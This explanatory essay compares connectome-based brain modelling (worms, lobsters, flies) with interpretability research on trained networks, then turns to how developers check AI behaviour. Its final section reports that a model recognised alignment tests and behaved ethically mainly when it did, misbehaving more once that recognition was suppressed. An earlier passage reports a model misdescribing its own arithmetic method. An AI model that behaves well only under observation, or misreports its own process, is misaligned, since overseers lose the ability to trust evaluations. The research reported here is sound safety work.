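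No single worm could supply all this, so the proposal depends on pooling data from many worms. Haspel and colleagues think this can work because a given neuron has much the same identity and role in every worm. They also admit that the wiring differs somewhat between worms, and they leave open whether the pooled data will produce a meaningful general model. Work on a much smaller circuit in the lobster gives reason to worry that it won't.

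### Many circuits, one rhythm

Three groups of neurons near a lobster's stomach fire in turn, in a cycle that repeats about every second and a half and is called the pyloric rhythm. Bursts from the first group, the pacemaker, silence the other two. When a burst ends, the second group, LP, recovers and fires, and then the third, PY, does the same.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely a lobster has to set the properties of this circuit. They simulated it with one model cell for each group and seven synapses between the cells. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from zero to very strong, and the other three could have any of six. They also had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in how many channels of each kind their membranes contained. Trying everything meant simulating

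5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000

circuits, which took several months on a cluster of computers.

About 4 million of the simulated circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. These circuits included all 150 combinations of model cells and the full range of strengths for six of the seven synapses. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% in all 15 features, most synapses varied over their whole range.

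This is the same degeneracy that Beer's walking networks showed, and it limits what anyone can infer from behaviour. An investigator who knew the rhythm perfectly would still have hundreds of thousands of candidate circuits. The lobster's wiring diagram would rule out only those in which some connection had a strength of zero. Even knowing the strengths of all the connections would not be enough to predict the rhythm, because some circuits with identical synapses but different cells produced very different rhythms.

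The simulation leaves it uncertain how much real lobsters vary. Prinz and colleagues point out that chemicals in the animal alter the circuit, so a real circuit has to work in several conditions, which fewer settings may allow. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a large database of simulations is a good way to find out how living circuits are built. Later work still supports the basic point that different settings can produce similar activity. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) linked each of a set of living neurons by computer to a simulated partner and found that a suitable choice of synapse strength could make up for differences between cells. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), researchers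 evolved model circuits of the kind Beer used for his agents and kept those with the same firing order and similar timing. Among these circuits, seven of the 15 adjustable numbers still spread over more than 94% of the allowed range.

Two circuits that look identical when left alone may respond differently when disturbed, and an investigator can use that difference to tell them apart. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into one neuron of a rhythmic circuit, which shifts the timing of the other neurons by an amount that depends on the strength of the connections.

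Degeneracy also makes averages unreliable. In *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) randomly varied the numbers of five kinds of channel in a model neuron and collected the versions that fired exactly one spike in each burst. When they built a neuron with the average number of each kind of channel, it fired three. Suppose, for example, that a neuron fires once only if two of its settings multiply to 16. Settings of 2 and 8 work, as do 8 and 2, but their averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25. Biologists who measure one property in each of many animals and combine the averages may therefore build a model that behaves like none of them. Randi and colleagues averaged responses across worms, and anyone who carries out Haspel's proposal will do the same unless they can measure enough in each animal to see which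 values occur together.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

The evidence that wiring diagrams help explain how brains work comes mainly from the fruit fly, *Drosophila*. In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A computer program used microscope images of the brain to infer which chemical each neuron releases, and this usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

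Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this diagram into a simulation with as few additions as possible. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses the total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When neuron i fires, it changes neuron j by

effect = sign of i × number of synapses from i to j × w,

where w is the strength of a single synapse. The researchers took the signs and numbers from the connectome and used one value of w for the whole brain. They left out differences between cell types, neuropeptides and learning.

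The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at which others began to fire. The model correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and ones that a fly needs in order to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons, when activated, would make the fly extend its proboscis, its feeding tube, and experiments with light on living flies confirmed this. When the researchers activated touch neurons in the antennae, the model identified the small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. Futurism puts the model's accuracy in predicting motor behaviour at 95%, but the study was about feeding and grooming, which are fairly direct responses to a sensation. The test was also easier than Randi's because it mostly checked which neurons respond, while Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of the responses for thousands of pairs of neurons.

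Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, estimated some of the missing numbers. They modelled the 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome fixed which cells connect, with how many synapses and with which sign. The researchers did not know how quickly each cell type responds, how active it is at rest or how strong a synapse between two given types is, so they set these values by using gradient descent to train the network to detect motion in videos. They used no recordings from flies in training, yet the model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

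Here the wiring provided much of what was missing, but only with a good guess about what the circuit is for, and nobody can make such a guess for most of the brain. Even with the guess, degeneracy remained. Fifty versions of the network, trained from different starting values, did not all give a particular cell type the same response to movement.

Wiring can also suggest a function to test. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, analysed the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system and predicted that they detect the orientation of edges, as part of a circuit for seeing shapes. But researchers can interpret the same wiring differently. Some noticed that short paths link almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which could mean that signals spread widely. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a simulation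 based on the same kind of data suggested instead that activity stays within small, independent groups of neurons. The paper concludes that researchers will have to stimulate neurons to find out how far signals travel.

### Virtual flies

In 2025 two groups published wiring diagrams that cover both the fly's brain and its nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. Researchers now have nearly all the wiring between a fly's senses and its muscles, and several have connected models of its nervous system to simulated bodies.

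The best-known attempt came from the company Eon Systems in March 2026. One of its founders posted a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and ate. According to Carboncopies, which supports brain emulation research, the chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had "uploaded" a fly, and millions of people saw the posts. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objected that a video was not enough and asked, for example, how the model could control a body without the equivalent of a spinal cord.

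The company's account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back. A few neurons that carry commands from the brain control direction and speed, while separate controllers, which learned to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The visual signals had little effect on what the fly did. Eon Systems does not regard the result as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour. The fly-like walk is also weak evidence for the brain model, because the walking comes from the controllers.

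*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak such evidence can be. The researchers connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to the body of a virtual fly. Signals from the fly's joints went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, and an artificial network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies. The worm's connections stayed fixed. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired network would have done as well, because all the learning took place in the artificial network that drove the legs.

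Their experiment means that a whole-animal simulation must be checked neuron by neuron before its behaviour counts as evidence that it works as the animal does. Prinz's circuits are another reason for this check, since hundreds of thousands of them would pass a test of the rhythm alone. The experiment does not discredit the models by Shiu and Lappalainen, which predicted the activity of particular neurons that biologists could then check.

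### What a trained network supplies

Someone with the weights of an artificial network has most of what these biologists lack. Each weight gives a connection's strength and sign, so neither has to be estimated from synapse counts or genes. Units affect one another only through steps the program specifies, not through drifting chemicals. The program also sets out how each unit turns its inputs into an output and the order in which units act, which biologists would have to measure separately for every neuron in the worm.

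The weights also determine which of many possible mechanisms the network uses. Two networks may give the same answers in different ways, as two lobsters may, but a researcher can study one network completely without averaging several. Averaging would be just as risky for networks. Suppose two networks are identical except that two neurons have swapped places, so that the first responds to dogs in one network and to cars in the other. Both networks work, but averaging their weights would make each of the two neurons respond to a mixture of dogs and cars.

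If Haspel and colleagues succeed, they will have a simulation that behaves like a worm and that they can stop, copy and alter. They regard this as a first step toward working out what the simulation's parts compute. People who study trained networks already have such a simulation, since a network's weights and program simulate it perfectly.

Fly biologists can draw on known cell types and functions, which researchers who study language models lack. Shiu and colleagues could test their model because earlier researchers had already discovered which neurons detect sugar and which one extends the proboscis, and Lappalainen and colleagues could sort tens of thousands of cells into 64 known types. A language model's inputs and outputs are just as easy to identify, because they are text, but its designers did not give the units in between types or names.

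## What weight access has revealed in trained networks

The units inside a language model are unlabeled, so researchers have to identify its parts before they can explain how those parts produce an answer. So far they have come close to doing this completely only for networks far smaller than those used in chatbots.

### A network that adds on a clock

In the best-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It saw only 30% of the 12,769 possible sums in training, but eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

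The researchers noticed that many of its internal values rose and fell in regular waves as the input number increased. They broke these patterns down into waves of different frequencies and found that only five frequencies mattered. For each frequency k, the network turns the number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and stores its cosine and sine. It does the same for b, then combines the two by a rule from school trigonometry:

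cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

Finally it gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + … + cos(w₅(a + b − c)).

At the correct answer, all five cosines equal 1 and the score is 5. Several frequencies are necessary because a single slow wave barely separates neighbouring answers. With a single cosine at k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998 instead of 1. With the five frequencies the network used (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the same wrong answer scores about −2.

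Nanda's group tested the account by ablation. Removing any of the five waves made the answers worse, while removing the other frequencies did no harm. The group also used copies of the network saved during training to explain grokking, the sudden jump in correct answers to new sums. The wave mechanism had been growing for thousands of steps before the jump, which came when the penalty on large weights removed the network's memorised answers.

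Networks that differ only slightly in design can learn different procedures for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that average the points for a and b on the circle instead of multiplying cosines and sines. The average points in the right direction, but it shrinks towards the centre when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. For such pairs, that frequency carries almost no information about the sum, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies. Both procedures give correct answers, and biologists call the same phenomenon in nerve circuits degeneracy.

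This is as full an explanation as anyone has for a trained network, and gradient descent produced the mechanism without help from the researchers. But the task has a compact solution, and the researchers knew enough mathematics to recognise it once they saw waves. Researchers studying a model that writes English can't count on either advantage.

### Tracing one answer at a time

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic have a more modest goal. They use what they call an attribution graph to try to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced one particular answer.

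They first trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of the model's neurons. It uses a much larger set of units, called features, and training penalises it for having many of them active at once. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, and only a small fraction respond to any given word. The researchers then ran the model on a prompt and recorded everything. They fixed the attention heads and the rescaling steps at the values these took on that prompt, and added a correction wherever the transcoder's imitation fell short. The result gives exactly the model's answer on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

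input to feature t = Σ (activity of s × weight from s to t) + corrections + a constant.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives an input of 5. If a "Texas" feature with activity 2 acts on it through a weight of 1.5, the "Texas" feature contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 of the 5. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows, remove the small ones, and group similar features by hand under labels such as "Texas".

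One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on that model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model computes the state as an intermediate step, even though the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

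In another test, the researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it". They expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the next line, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, but features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

Researchers traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the total, another works out that its last digit is 5, and the two together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers could tell this explanation was wrong because they had traced the computation inside the model.

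The published examples come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked, and even those graphs are incomplete. They show what an attention head passed on but not why it attended to one word and ignored another, because the method fixes the attention in advance. The corrections also have no labels, so what passes through them is unexplained. They can be large. In tests on a smaller model, a version that ran on the transcoder alone, without corrections, picked the same next word as the original only about half the time. Each graph also covers only one prompt.

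Others have begun to rebuild the method on open models. For Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, researchers trained transcoders for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on 100 million words and word fragments from the web.

The chip experiment suggests that investigators have to borrow a hypothesis from somewhere, and in 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues borrowed one from neuroscience. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that many specialised processes run in the brain at once, and that a small shared "workspace" makes a few selected contents available to all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral*, Anthropic has noted similarities between this workspace and a structure in Claude that it calls J-space, and Claude loses its ability to reason across several steps without it. The theory would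 predict this loss, but it would also occur if J-space were simply a busy channel that many computations pass through, so the ablation alone doesn't establish that J-space is a workspace. As the zebra finch experiments suggest, a sudden deletion can also disturb circuits that merely depend on the missing part.

### What a readable network costs

Attribution graphs are meant to simplify a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead tried to train networks that would be simple from the start. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

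They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when they fixed everything else at its average activity. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from it. The model then writes the matching mark.

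The researchers also found that the model determines how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They predicted that a long enough text would dilute the average, and they made the model fail this way. Predicting behaviour in a new condition is stronger evidence for their explanation than a tidy diagram.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. At that rate, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost at least $10 billion. The researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They reported early attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people could use the sparse model to interpret the ordinary one.

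As in Clune and colleagues' evolved networks, a pressure towards few connections produced separate, readable parts. But networks trained this way need far more computation to match the ability of ordinary ones, which explains why developers do not adopt the method. It is also a reason to think that ordinary networks gain something from their tangled structure. Part of that gain may come from computer chips, which multiply full tables of numbers much faster than tables that are mostly zeros.

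### Scores that untrained networks also earn

Sparse autoencoders, which Goodfire used on the genome model Evo 2, are the most common way of separating a network's activity into features. Researchers usually judge them by two scores. The first measures how well the features reconstruct the original activity. The second measures how accurately a language model can predict which new texts will activate a feature, using a description it wrote from examples.

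One group of researchers applied the method to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The features it found had scores broadly similar to those from trained networks, both for how well they rebuilt the network's activations and for how well they could be described.

A language model starts by turning each word into a list of numbers, and even random layers pass on lists that differ from word to word. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "Tuesday", and another language model can describe it correctly, but the description is about the text rather than anything the network learned. The researchers suggest two possible causes. Text may contain more concepts than dimensions, in an overlapping form that a random network largely preserves, or the random network may create the overlap.

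They argue that the usual average scores cannot show whether a given sparse autoencoder has found features that come from learned computation, and they recommend comparing every result with one from a suitable random network. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks, where some features clearly do come from learned computation.

In a newer method, Anthropic (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal state in words, and a third model to rebuild the state from that description. The training rewards only accurate rebuilding, yet the descriptions read as plausible interpretations, and by Anthropic's measurements they became more informative during training. Rebuilding is a demanding check because a vague description would lose information. But it tests only whether the description contains the information in the state. Testing whether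 the model uses that information requires an intervention.

### Two circuits that both pass

Interventions may also fail to decide between incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Inside one network, they found dozens of circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had, on average, hundreds of possible assignments of logical operations to its neurons. When they started from a known algorithm and searched the network for it, it again fitted in many places.

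A constructed example shows how this can happen. XOR is the same as "A or B, but not both", and also the same as "A without B, or B without A". Suppose a network has four middle neurons, which compute "A or B", "A and B", "A without B" and "B without A". Its output is

½ × [(A or B) − (A and B)] + ½ × [(A without B) + (B without A)],

and it answers "true" whenever the output is above ¼. Delete the last two neurons, and the first two still give ½ or 0, which is right every time. Delete the first two instead, and the others also get every case right. A researcher who had found either pair would have an ablation experiment to show that it was enough.

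A complete account of this example would list both pairs. Cases where a single set of neurons has several possible interpretations are harder, because listing the interpretations does not settle which one is the explanation. Adding requirements, such as agreement at every intermediate step or correct predictions about many different interventions, rules out some candidates, but nobody has shown that the usual requirements leave only one in a large model. A circuit that passes an ablation test may therefore be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being the reason the network produces it.

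### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Researchers use features, transcoders and sparse training because they believe neurons in ordinary networks are too muddled to read directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argues that this belief rests on misread evidence, including some of his own.

The most famous evidence was a neuron called 4e:55 in InceptionV1, Google's image classifier from 2014. In a 2020 paper, Olah, Cammarata and others presented it as a neuron that responded to two unrelated things, the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle share. He says he saw this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds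 to pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains, and round shapes inhibit it. On 30 October Cammarata revised his essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

The V shape fits cases nobody had in mind when they named the neuron, which counts against the objection that a determined observer can find a unifying description for any two things. The neuron fires for pool tables, which the label "cats and cars" would not lead anyone to expect, and the Hindustan Times mentions that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The revised description still matters to a safety auditor, who cannot tell whether a network has detected a cat just from knowing that it has detected a V.

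Cammarata also withdraws his interpretation of the circuit that first suggested superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature whose signal seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another circuit of the same form.

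His most informative experiment was to retrain InceptionV1, which originally had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. He kept the size and training data the same but added design improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the small versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This does not fit the idea that networks overlap unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, which would have made the small versions the most muddled.

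Cammarata calls what remains recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from its original job to related ones during training, as in the example that runs from "iy" to "do it yourself". thezvi quotes another of his examples in *I Can See Everything*. A neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. Once decoded, the web addresses contained words with "pr", and the Bengali also turned out to fit the pattern.

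Other work on the same image network, however, suggests that its early layers contain concepts that no neuron represents alone. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to these layers, where earlier researchers had found neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. The autoencoders found more curve detectors that were not visible in single neurons and that filled gaps in the set. They also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret. But an autoencoder with more features than the network has neurons tends to split things up, and it could split a coherent neuron into narrower pieces as readily as a polysemantic one.

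The dispute also concerns both polysemanticity and superposition, which are easy to confuse. A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, and a network can have clear neurons and still overlap its concepts elsewhere. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, each of which adds its own pattern to the list of 1,600 numbers that passes between the layers. At most 1,600 patterns can be fully independent in such a list, so the others must overlap with them even if every neuron has one clear job. Cammarata's evidence is about what neurons respond to, so it is of little help in judging how much these patterns interfere with one another.

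### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that spread fastest came from language models. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. The Hindustan Times reports that he now estimates about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a larger and much newer model from Alibaba, his preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

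A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In Qwen's design, each neuron calculates

activity = S(g·x) × (u·x),

where g·x and u·x are two weighted sums of its inputs and S is a soft cut-off that works as a gate. If the gate is open, the activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two cases may have different meanings. Counting poles separately is therefore reasonable, but it makes the figure higher than a count of neurons would be. If 90% of poles were clear and the two ends of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would be clear at both ends.

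The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same neurons but measure different things. In 2023 the language model GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron, then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text. For 1.7% of the neurons, or 5,203, the predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, which means the description accounted for at least about half of the variation. The 2026 test was whether a neuron had one main meaning. A neuron that responds only to text about the *Titanic*, but with unpredictable strength, would fail the 2023 test and pass the 2026 one.

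Sampling error cannot explain the rise from 1.7% to 90%, because with 500 neurons it is only about four percentage points either way. Better tools explain some of the rise, since Cammarata now works with AI systems much more capable than GPT-4. Nobody seems to have run the old test with the new tools, so it is unknown how much of the rise is progress and how much comes from a more lenient standard. thezvi also says the two figures are not directly comparable, though he considers the work good and important.

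Cammarata himself warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure, which depends on how weak a response the examiner counts. The *Titanic* neuron, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these belong to the same job is a matter of choice. Counting only strong responses, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, based on small samples. The count also depends on how the examiner divides a neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that breaks a neuron's description into single conditions, groups them by meaning, and explains each group separately. The system divides one neuron into a group about causes and a group about prepositions, but Cammarata would rather treat this as one neuron with a few related meanings.

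### What the critics accept and reject

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Head Topics, he also argues that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits, an objection that would stand even if the 90% were exact. His related worry about guaranteeing a complete picture is part of the problem of checking what a system will do.

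Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, cites two other critics. Christopher Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, says people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Similarly, a person might know most of the words in a foreign legal code and still be unable to say what the law requires.

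The essay was informal and had not been peer reviewed. On 10 November, Goodfire, which employs Cammarata and sells interpretability, followed it with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports three results on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each word.

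They found that the model relies mostly on a few strong neuron responses. When they deleted the weakest 92.2% of the neurons' activity on each run, the model's error rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what made each neuron fire and what its output did next, and found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest. One exception is a neuron that mostly has to do with Colorado but occasionally with tornadoes.

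Their last result comes closest to testing prediction. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. When a neuron was ablated, simulating its strong responses from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that excited neurons more than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

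The 95% is less impressive in ordinary use than it sounds, because strong responses are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. In 1,000 passages, the judge would usually catch the real case but also raise about 50 false alarms. Random text is also an easy contrast, since even the description "places in America" would separate Colorado from most of it. The 73% is more informative, though it covers only the strong responses. Tigges and colleagues admit that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

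### Tests from outside Goodfire

Work from outside Goodfire also supports reading neurons directly. Nine months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder features. They used this to trace circuits through the neurons themselves. If their result holds widely, researchers could draw something like an attribution graph without first training a transcoder, and so avoid the errors that transcoders introduce in imitating the model.

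*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to a model's output when it fires, whereas most studies examine what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would seem polysemantic to anyone who looked only at its inputs, and its automatic description does not mention "John" at all, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

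In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. The 1% figure supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't confirm his 90%, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once.

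In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the two researchers also tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output pattern to a model's activity steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Sparse autoencoders and trained steering methods need training data and computing time, whereas neurons are already part of the model.

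The nearest thing to a replication is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post that tested only the claim that few neurons matter at a time. inneratom-ai objected that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model, in which keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in each layer's chosen blocks had raised the error by 2.9%. The post measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion weights, had to keep to stay within the same increase in error.

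The share fell as models grew, as one would expect from Cammarata's account, but it was much higher than 7.8% in Google's Gemma 3 family, falling from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed for each token still rose, because larger models have so many more neurons, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest.

This bears on Nanda's point about connections, but not on whether each neuron has a readable job. Even in Goodfire's model, 320 active neurons in one layer and 320 in the next make 102,400 pairs that might affect each other on a single token. An examiner can use the weights to rule out most of them, but the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of active neurons, so 20 times as many active neurons means 400 times as many pairs.

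## From explaining a system to checking what it will do

Before releasing a network, a developer needs to know how it will behave, even if no one can explain how it works. If trained networks prove as opaque as genomes and brains, developers will be like doctors, who prescribe drugs for bodies they only partly understand. Being able to read a network would let developers check its mechanisms as well as its behavior, though they may still miss an important one.

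### What a clean record establishes

Medicine relies mainly on trials. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a safe and reasonably effective drug even if nobody knows its mechanism of action, the biological interaction that produces its effect. One example is metformin, a type 2 diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and is still not fully understood.

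Such cases are a minority. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found that the mechanism was unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and for 12 of the 424 that the European Medicines Agency approved. But a regulator who knows which enzyme a drug blocks still can't predict everything the drug will do in a patient, so companies have to run trials. Knowledge of the mechanism sometimes lets a company shorten or skip the middle phase of testing, and *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* argues that it already influences approval in many ways that regulators should make explicit.

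A trial in which nothing goes wrong still leaves some risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded fellow surgeons of this when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications at all. Let p be the chance that any one operation goes wrong. The chance that n independent operations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

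(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without an injury can say only that the injury rate is below 3%, and a developer who has run 10,000 clean trials of a network can say only that its failure rate is below 0.03%. If the network handles ten million conversations a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million clean trials.

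The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators require the rule and that it also works for subgroups of patients. If none of 3,000 patients has a side effect, the limit on its rate is 0.1%. If only 60 of them are over 80, the limit for patients over 80 is 5%. If the trial excluded pregnant women, the rule gives no limit for them.

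### What copies and replays add

A developer can test a language model on three million prompts, but almost no drug could be tested in that many trials. Every copy of the model is identical, so the results don't depend on which copy the developer tests. If a prompt produces a failure, the developer can replay it exactly, change one word and see whether the failure goes away, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient the same first dose twice.

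A prompt that makes one copy of a network fail will also make identical copies fail, whereas one patient's bad reaction to a drug does not make the next patient react. Someone who discovers such a prompt can publish it. The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble a random sample of the trials, but a user looking for a failure does not choose prompts at random. The record also applies to only one set of weights. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, but developers retrain their models often, and strictly they should start counting again each time. Another model usually judges the three million answers, and if it misses failures, the record will omit them.

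A model may also behave differently in tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers found that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. They identified a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

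If 1,000 test scenarios had shown no misbehaviour, the rule of three would have put the rate below 0.3%. That bound would have been correct for situations the model recognised as tests but badly wrong for others. The 8% is uncertain too, because subtracting the direction might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda's team doubts this but considers it important to check. More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to write, partly because the model can detect text written by another language model, which rules out most low-effort ways of producing them.

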